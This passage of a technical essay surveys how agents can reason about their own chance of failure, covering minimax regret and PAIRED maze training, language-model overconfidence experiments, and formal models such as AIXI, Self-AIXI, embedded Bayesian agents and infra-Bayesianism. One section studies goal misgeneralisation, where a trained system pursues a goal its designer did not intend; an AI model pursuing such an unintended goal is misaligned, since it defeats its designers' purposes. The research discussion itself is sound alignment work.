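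If a maze is impossible, both agents score zero and the adversary gains nothing. If the agents earn more for finishing quickly, the adversary does best with the easiest maze that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist cannot. As the protagonist improves, the adversary has to build harder mazes.

Dennis proves that the protagonist has a minimax regret policy if training reaches an equilibrium and the adversary and antagonist together respond as well as possible to the protagonist. The proof treats those two as one player in a zero-sum game over regret. The strategy-referential reading of the regret claim uses the same game, but here the designer doesn't have to supply the right prior, because the adversary learns which environments to use. However, training with several agents may never reach an equilibrium.

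Dennis also explains when minimax regret is a sensible goal. Suppose rewards fall into a range for success and a range for failure, and the gap between the ranges is wider than either range. If some policy succeeds wherever success is possible, minimax regret selects a policy that does so. Maximin doesn't guarantee this. For example, it ranks a policy that earns 0 in both of two worlds above one that earns 100 in the first and −1 in the second.

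Maximising the average can fail too. In another of Dennis's examples, a safe policy earns 75 in each of five worlds. Five risky policies each earn 100 in four of the worlds and 0 in the other, which is a different world for each policy. If all worlds are equally likely, each risky policy earns 80 on average, so maximising the average picks a risky one. But a risky policy's largest regret is 100, compared with 25 for the safe policy, so minimax regret picks the safe one.

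This result depends on the agent not randomising. If it chooses among the five risky policies with equal probability, it earns 80 on average in every world, and its largest regret is 20. Minimax regret then ranks the mixture above the safe policy, even though the mixture fails one time in five.

In the maze experiments, the agent could see only a small area around it. The adversary placed the agent, then the goal, then one obstacle at a time. After training, the researchers tested the agents in mazes they had not seen, some of which people had designed to be difficult. They trained each method five times and ran ten trials per test maze for each trained agent. In the two hardest mazes, the success rates were:

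| Test maze | Domain randomisation | Adversary that minimises reward | PAIRED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labyrinth | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| Maze | 0% | 0% | 18% |

All the methods did well in an empty room, and the differences grew as the tests became harder. PAIRED was the only method that kept producing mazes with longer paths to the goal as training went on. It clearly improved on the alternatives of the time, though its agents still failed most trials in the two hardest mazes.

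The researchers also trained a simulated one-legged hopping robot while an adversary applied forces to its joints. They raised the adversary's strength from 10 to 100 per cent of the robot's own over 300 rounds of training. At full strength, an adversary that minimised reward made the task impossible, and the robot's reward fell to zero and stayed there. The PAIRED adversary kept the task feasible, and the robot trained against it coped better when the researchers later changed its physical conditions.

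### Regret and goal misgeneralisation

More recent work uses regret to address goal misgeneralisation, in which a system remains capable in new situations but pursues a goal its designer did not intend. Dennis had suggested making the system doubt that it has picked the right goal wherever its training left the goal ambiguous. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, including Dennis, 2025) instead changes which situations the system trains on.

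Their example is a mouse that searches a maze for cheese, which is usually in the top-left corner. Suppose the cheese is there in 99 of every 100 training mazes, and finding it is worth 1. A mouse that always goes to the corner earns 0.99 on average. If training stops once the score is within 0.01 of the best possible, the mouse may keep this habit. If the cheese is somewhere else in every maze after training, the mouse earns nothing. An adversary that maximises regret would expose the habit during training by choosing only mazes where the cheese is elsewhere, which would make the mouse's regret 1.

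Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove general versions of both halves of this example. If the situations that distinguish the two goals are rare enough in training, a policy can score close to the best possible average while pursuing the wrong goal. But a policy whose worst-case regret is within some margin of the minimum will score within that margin of the best possible on any later mixture of the same situations. The second result assumes the policy can observe which situation it is in. If it sees only part of the situation, the guarantee must allow for the regret that no policy could avoid.

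The proof also requires that the system can train in the distinguishing situations and that the reward is correct there. In the mouse example, the designer must be able to generate mazes with the cheese away from the corner and reward the mouse for finding the cheese. The method therefore helps only with rare situations that the designer thought to include and can simulate and reward correctly.

In experiments in simulated grid worlds, domain randomisation led to goal misgeneralisation. Regret-based methods were more robust, but they did not always find a minimax regret policy and sometimes produced agents with the wrong goal. The more advanced of these methods failed less often. The paper also finds that training for the best worst-case reward can produce goal misgeneralisation when even the best policy earns little in some situations. This is a milder version of the problem with impossible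 mazes, since an adversary that minimises reward can concentrate on those situations without testing which goal the agent has learned.

### Whether language models can use such a claim

A designer can tell a language model "you will probably fail at this" in plain English, without constructing a prior or training an adversary. This could improve the model's decisions if its estimate of its own chances affects what it does.

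Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested this link by offering models a series of paid programming contracts that they could accept or decline. A model earned $1 for each accepted contract it completed successfully and lost $1 for each one it failed. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model had an even chance of being able to do any given one. On average, a model that accepted everything would make no profit, and one that perfectly predicted its own success would make $0.50 per contract. Each model saw nine contracts in a row, with its earlier decisions and results still in view, and the researchers repeated this 512 times. They turned off extended reasoning so that models could not solve a task before estimating their chances.

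All the models were overconfident, and their estimates stayed above 50 per cent even after they had seen themselves fail half the time. Given those estimates, their choices were still roughly consistent with maximising expected utility. They resemble the agent with the broken engine, which chooses sensibly given its belief that it has a 0.9 chance of success.

Experience helped some models more than others. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had learned to accept only about half the time, and its profits rose. GPT 4.1 hardly changed and continued to make almost nothing. Sonnet's stated chance of success fell much less than its acceptance rate, which Barkan and colleagues interpret as a sign of risk aversion. Sonnet's learning resembles that of Dennis's proposed agent, which tracks its own record in the stock market, although the models also saw each task and could try to judge it separately.

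Later studies also find overconfidence. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) report that some agents predicted a 77 per cent success rate but succeeded 22 per cent of the time. The agents' estimates were most accurate when the researchers told them to treat the assessment as a search for bugs, an informal way of asking them to assume that something is wrong with their work. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models estimated their chances of success on computer-terminal tasks before starting. On one set of tasks, the average estimate exceeded the true success rate by 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2 and by 38 points for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. On a harder set, both models lowered their estimates, but their success rates fell further, so the gaps grew by 2 to 3 points.

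Barkan and colleagues gave the models evidence of past failures, which differs from telling them that they will fail. A model that believed such a claim would probably act on it, but the benefit would depend on the stakes. If it applied "you will probably fail" to every contract, it would decline them all and earn nothing, which is no better than accepting them all. To make a profit, it would have to know which tasks it could do, and the models improved only slightly at this with experience. If a failure cost $3 instead of $1, accepting every contract would lose $1 per contract on average, and a model that believed the claim would avoid that loss.

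## Other formal models of agents that reason about their own policy

A language model can process "you will probably fail" like any other sentence, but its designer can prove very little about what it will do next. Researchers have described idealised agents that are easier to prove things about, and some of them have beliefs about their own behaviour. This section covers whether a designer could give any of these agents the claim "your chance of success is at most one half" without explaining why the agent would fail.

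### AIXI and its prior over environments

Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000. At each step, AIXI takes an action a and receives a percept e, which consists of an observation and a reward. Its hypotheses are environments. An environment ν gives the probability of each percept, given the action and the history h of everything that has happened so far. AIXI predicts the next percept with a weighted average of its environments:

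ξ(e | h, a) = Σ_ν w(ν | h) · ν(e | h, a)

The weights w start from a prior that favours environments with short programs, and AIXI updates them by Bayes' rule. It then compares every possible plan for its future actions and takes the first action of the best one. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues point out in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023) that no computer could run AIXI, because its hypotheses cover all computable environments.

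Besides engine faults, these hypotheses include a computable environment in which the car never starts, whatever repair the agent tries. A designer could therefore, without describing a fault, keep only the environments in which no course of action has more than an even chance of success. But the designer would then be telling the agent "you will probably fail whatever you do", which is a claim about the world. In Dennis's engine example, the car would start if the agent adjusted the timing, so the designer would have removed the true environment from the prior. Bayes' rule can never restore a hypothesis with probability zero.

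Shifting the weights would be safer. If the designer gives the hopeless environments 99 per cent of the weight and the agent's original beliefs 1 per cent, draining the fuel is worth at most 25 × (0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.9), or 12.6. The agent then pays the mechanic, but could still change its mind in response to evidence. This is much like adding an unfixable seventh fault to the engine.

AIXI can also become pessimistic through experience, because each losing trade increases the weight it gives to environments in which its trades lose money. But no set of environments corresponds to the claim that its own policy will fail in a world where another policy would succeed.

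AIXI does not have a complete model of itself. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the theory of AI alignment, gave two reasons why an agent cannot have one. First, if someone shows the agent a prediction of what it will do, it may do the opposite. Second, the agent has to calculate with all its hypotheses, which takes more computing power than any one of them describes, so none of them can fully describe the agent.

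The first reason applies to forecasts of a choice, which Dennis excludes because the agent can refute them by choosing differently. It does not apply to the claim "your chance of success is at most one half" if the agent has no policy that is sure to do better. The second reason rules out a complete model of oneself, but an agent could believe the claim about its chance of success without such a model.

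### An agent that predicts its own actions

Catt and colleagues define a variant called Self-AIXI, which learns to predict its own behaviour. It has the same weights w over environments, plus a second set of weights ω over policies. It values an action by averaging over both:

Q(h, a) = Σ_π Σ_ν ω(π | h) · w(ν | h) · Q(h, a; π, ν)

The last term is the expected discounted reward from taking action a now and following policy π afterwards, in environment ν. Self-AIXI takes the action with the highest value. AIXI assumes it will act optimally later, while Self-AIXI predicts its later actions from its past ones. Each action it chooses is at least as good as its own forecast, and its forecasts improve because they draw on these actions.

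The designer can use this to make the agent underestimate its chance of following through. Suppose that entering a race gives a reward of −1 and finishing it gives a reward of 5. After entering, the agent decides whether to keep training. If the designer chooses ω so that Self-AIXI expects to keep training with probability 0.1, it values entering at 0.1 × 5 − 1 = −0.5 and doesn't enter. AIXI would value entering at 4. Self-AIXI would in fact keep training if it entered, since giving up earns no reward, but it never enters and so never gets the evidence that would correct its prediction.

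Catt and colleagues prove that the expected performance of Self-AIXI approaches that of AIXI, under an assumption that excludes cases like this one. The assumption is roughly that the agent's forecast of its own future behaviour is not much worse after actions it avoids than after actions it takes. They conjecture that this assumption holds except in some exotic classes of environments. The proof also requires the weights ω to include Self-AIXI's own policy. In a small experiment, a computable approximation of Self-AIXI did better than a comparable approximation of AIXI in three environments and equally well in two others.

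The doubt in the race example is a forecast of the agent's later choices. A claim about success also has to link the agent's policy to the environment, and Self-AIXI cannot represent such a link. It updates ω from its actions and w from its percepts and always multiplies the two, so its beliefs about its policy and its environment stay independent given the history.

In guess the bit, for example, suppose the agent either always guesses 0 or always guesses 1, the bit is fixed at 0 or 1, and all four combinations are equally likely. The claim "Your chance of success is at most one half" rules out the two combinations in which the agent guesses correctly, leaving the other two with a probability of one half each. But if the agent stores this result as one belief about its policy and another about the bit, each belief is still fifty-fifty. Multiplying them gives all four combinations a probability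 of one quarter again, so the agent loses the information it got from the claim.

### Hypotheses that include the agent

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) describe embedded Bayesian agents whose hypotheses are universes. Each universe combines an environment with the agent's own policy, so it gives probabilities for the agent's actions as well as its percepts. The agent keeps a single set of weights over universes, so its own actions can be evidence about the rest of the universe.

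A designer can enter the claim directly in this model, because "the agent has at most an even chance of success" is true in some universes and false in others. The designer removes the universes where the claim is false, without specifying what is wrong with the engine. A universe where the timing is off and the agent pays the mechanic remains, although another policy would have fixed the car.

The agent must then assign probabilities to its own actions, which some philosophers reject. It also applies the evidential rule to single actions instead of whole policies. In Dennis's version of "guess the bit", which has three equally likely procedures, the claim leaves four equally likely combinations: each fixed guess paired with the bit that makes it wrong, and the coin toss paired with either bit.

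If the agent learns only that it has guessed 0, it might always guess 0, or it might have tossed a coin. The probability that the bit is 0 is then (¼ × ½) / (¼ + ¼ × ½ + ¼ × ½), which is one quarter. By symmetry, guessing 1 also has a one-quarter chance of being right. Under the agent-referential reading, always guessing 0 is worth 0 and tossing a coin is worth one half. An agent that compares single actions misses this difference, so the claim gives it no reason to toss a coin.

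Embedded agents can believe that their policy is linked to the environment even before anyone makes a claim. Meulemans and colleagues prove that they always do under a prior that favours simple universes. If an agent's program is 1,000 bits long, a universe with two copies of the agent takes little more than 1,000 bits to describe, while a universe with two unrelated agents of that size takes about 2,000. The prior roughly halves a universe's weight for each extra bit, so universes with similar agents start with much more weight. An embedded agent playing the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself can therefore treat its own cooperation as evidence that the copy will cooperate.

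### The grain of truth

Proofs that Bayesian agents learn usually require the prior to give the truth some positive weight w, a condition called a grain of truth. A classic theorem then guarantees that the largest difference between the agent's probability and the true probability for any event, however far in the future, shrinks to zero with probability 1 as the agent gains experience. The environment doesn't have to be stable and may contain other agents that are also learning. A small w is not a great obstacle, because the bound on the agent's total prediction error grows only with the logarithm of 1/w. For example, the bound for a weight of one in a million is twice the bound for one in a thousand.

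The condition is hard to meet when agents model each other. In a repeated game, two players each show a coin. The first wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. The first player thinks that the second always shows heads or always shows tails, so the first player's best policy is to copy the second player's last move. If the second player also considers only those two policies, it has not considered copying. Once it does, its best policy becomes alternating between heads and tails, which the first player has not considered. Each policy that one player adds can change that player's best policy to one the other has not considered.

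A solution needs a set of hypotheses that contains the best policies of the agents that use it. According to Meulemans and colleagues, earlier researchers found such sets for agents that leave themselves out of their hypotheses. One method uses reflective oracles, hypothetical devices that can answer questions about programs that consult the same device. Kosoy told Filan that this method was fragile because the agents must agree in advance on an oracle and a prior. For embedded agents, Meulemans and colleagues construct an alternative, the Reflective Universal Inductor, and prove that it exists. It can make consistent predictions about universes containing agents that use the same inductor, but it is a mathematical ideal, not a practical program.

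Meulemans and colleagues prove that if embedded agents have a grain of truth, their behaviour converges to what they call a subjective embedded equilibrium. In this equilibrium, each agent's policy is very nearly the best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its behaviour is related to everyone else's. They also prove that agents come to respond to their true similarities to one another, but this result requires further conditions.

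When a designer adds a claim, the true universe includes whatever the agent does after hearing it. Removing universes changes the agent's beliefs and may change its policy, and the universe with the new policy must be one of those that remain. Dennis deals with the same circularity by looking for a fixed point. The existing proof covers the original prior, so the designer would have to check the condition again.

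Second, the agent's predictions become accurate only for what actually happens. An agent that hears its repairs will fail, and always pays the mechanic instead, can predict its payments perfectly without ever learning whether its repairs would have worked.

### Beliefs as sets of distributions

Kosoy developed infra-Bayesianism with Alex Appel for agents whose hypotheses do not include the truth. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions that is convex (it contains every mixture of its members) and closed (it contains its limits). For example, the hypothesis "every even-numbered bit is 0" is the set of all distributions in which those bits are certain to be 0. The odd-numbered bits can follow any pattern, even one that no computer could produce. A Bayesian agent would have to assign probabilities to the odd-numbered bits too, and could be badly wrong about them.

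The agent values a policy by its expected utility under the worst distribution in the set, and picks the policy with the highest value. Dennis interprets this rule, called maximin, as a claim about the policy. If the agent has several hypotheses, it gives each a prior weight and averages their worst-case values. It uses ordinary probabilities where it has grounds for choosing them, and sets of distributions where it has none, a situation economists call Knightian uncertainty.

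The claim "Your chance of success is at most one half" fits this form well because the distributions that satisfy it form a closed convex set, and the designer can leave everything else unspecified. The distributions can also cover complete histories, including the agent's own actions. The claim is then true of an agent that pays the mechanic, even if another repair would have worked.

### A small Newcomb problem

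Infra-Bayesianism can also represent environments that depend on the agent's policy. For example, in one version of Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, the transparent box contains 1 and the opaque box contains either 10 or nothing. The agent treats either prediction as possible and does not try to calculate what the predictor will do.

With worst-case reasoning alone, the agent would make the wrong choice. Taking one box could earn 0 and taking both could earn 1, so it would take both. Kosoy's solution is to add a rule that the agent receives unbounded reward if it ever proves the prediction wrong:

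| Policy | Predictor expects one box | Predictor expects two boxes | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 10 | Unbounded | 10 |
| Take both boxes | Unbounded | 1 | 1 |

The worst case is now always a correct prediction, so the agent takes one box. It never receives the unbounded reward, because the predictor is never wrong. Kosoy at first considered this ad hoc, but later found a more natural basis for it. If a hypothesis makes some event impossible, the set of distributions for that event is empty, and the minimum of an empty set is infinite by convention.

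This version works only for deterministic policies. An agent that based its choice on a coin toss the predictor could not foresee would have an even chance of proving either prediction wrong, so its expected reward would be unbounded.

The agent must also have some chance of testing the prediction. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the large box only if it expects the agent to leave the small one behind on seeing the large one full. An agent that would leave the small box behind in that case can still find the large box empty because the prediction was wrong. It then takes the 1 in the small box and cannot show that the predictor made a mistake. In the worst case, it earns the same as an agent that would take both boxes, so it has no reason to prefer the better policy.

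Kosoy told Filan that this approach works in problems where the outcome does not depend on what the agent would do in situations with zero probability. A little randomness can fix the transparent version, though Kosoy considers this repair somewhat "hacky". If the large box is sometimes full by accident, the agent may get to refute a wrong prediction, and any chance of unbounded reward changes the worst case.

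Infra-Bayesian agents also update differently from ordinary Bayesian agents. Kosoy illustrates why this is needed with an example in which a predictor tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $1 million, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Agents with a policy of paying gain $499,950 on average. But once the coin has landed heads, an ordinary Bayesian agent refuses to pay because paying would only lose it $100.

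An infra-Bayesian agent stores two numbers with each distribution. The first is the original probability of the branch it is in, here one half. The second is the value its policy earns in the branches that did not happen, here $500,000 if its policy is to pay. It therefore still values paying at ½ × (−$100) + $500,000 and refusing at $0. Its update depends on its policy as well as on the evidence.

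### Why the claim can backfire

The engine claim has the intended effect if it is the only thing an infra-Bayesian agent believes about its repairs. The worst distribution in the set gives every repair zero chance of success, so each repair is worth 0 and the agent pays the mechanic. Tossing a coin to choose between draining the fuel and paying, which got around Dennis's formula, is worth only 10, because the agent no longer has a separate belief that the fault is water.

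However, the number in the claim has no effect, because "at most one half" and "at most nine tenths" both allow a chance of zero, and the agent considers only the worst case. An agent that treated the fault as completely unknown would have paid without hearing either claim, since paying guarantees 20 and choosing one of the six repairs at random guarantees an average of only about 4.2. The claim rules out good outcomes, which a worst-case agent does not rely on.

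The result is worse if the designer also wants the agent to keep its belief that there is a 0.9 chance of water in the fuel. If the agent drains the fuel, its chance of success would have to be both 0.9 and at most 0.5. No distribution satisfies both conditions, so the set for this policy is empty. The agent treats an empty set as unbounded reward, under the same rule that solved Newcomb's problem, so the warning causes it to drain the fuel. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor could always choose a prediction that matched the agent's policy, but here the designer has fixed the probabilities of the faults, so nothing can adjust to make the claim true.

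The designer can avoid this by treating the claim and the original belief as two separate hypotheses. The agent then pays once the claim's weight exceeds 1/9. This is the same threshold as for an unfixable seventh fault, but the designer doesn't have to invent a false fault.

### The first experiments

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) present what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent. It handles only problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing states. To make the calculations feasible, the program stores only the corners of each set of distributions, since the worst case is always at a corner.

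One test uses the Newcomb payoffs above with an imperfect predictor of accuracy α. If the agent takes one box with probability p, the predictor expects one box with probability p(2α − 1) + 1 − α. The agent's expected reward is then

11 − 10α + p(20α − 11)

The program should always take one box if the predictor's accuracy, α, is above 0.55 and always take both if it is below 0.55. At an accuracy of 0.9, taking one box earns 9 on average and taking both earns 2. The program made the best choice at each accuracy the researchers tested.

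The agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so it had nothing to learn. Each policy also led to a single known distribution, so the worst case was the ordinary average. Aryal and colleagues say that their agent takes one box for the correct reason and an evidential agent does so for a different reason, but this test cannot distinguish the two because both make the same choice. The test does show that an agent can handle this problem if its designer specifies how the environment depends on the agent's policy, as in Dennis's B(σ).

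Worst-case reasoning matters more in their "trap bandit" test, where an agent repeatedly chooses between two arms of a slot machine. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent has to learn which is which. In a risky world, the better-paying arm also has a small chance of costing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has ordinary probabilities for which arm pays more, but none for whether the world is risky. The Bayesian agents have a prior for both. The table shows each agent's total regret at the end of a run, for agents that always choose the arm they currently value most:

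| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

The infra-Bayesian agent avoids the disaster that a badly wrong prior can cause, but a Bayesian agent with the right prior does just as well. When almost all worlds are safe, the infra-Bayesian agent has about 100 times the Bayesian agent's median regret, because it keeps choosing the worse arm to avoid a trap that is rarely there.

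The wrong prior in this test is also extreme. The regret figures imply that the trap is triggered on about 1 per cent of pulls, for an average loss of 10 per pull. A Bayesian agent that knew which arm gave the higher reward would then value that arm at 0.7 − 10r, where r is its probability that the world is risky. It would prefer the safer arm, worth 0.3, if r was above 4 per cent, so a moderately cautious prior would have prevented most of the damage. The designer also had to tell the infra-Bayesian agent that such traps might exist, although not how probable they were.

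### Stating the claim and learning it

The models differ in which form of the claim a designer can enter, and in what the agent has to find out for itself:

| Model | What the designer can state | What the agent has to learn | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | "You will probably fail whatever you do" | That its own choices tend to fail | A grain of truth; no computer can run it |
| Self-AIXI | A forecast of its later choices | Its policy and its environment, separately | Its own policy must be among its hypotheses; an unproved assumption about actions it avoids; no computer can run the full version |
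| Embedded Bayesian agents | The claim itself, as a set of universes | How its behaviour is related to the rest of the universe | A grain of truth that includes its own policy; probabilities for its own actions; an idealised predictor |
| Infra-Bayesian agents | The claim itself, as a set of distributions | Which of its hypotheses hold | Caution that can be expensive in safe worlds; the claim must fit its other beliefs; working programs only for small problems |

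Learning can replace the claim only if the agent can fail and still try again. The agent with the broken engine has time for only one repair, so its designer has to state the claim in advance.
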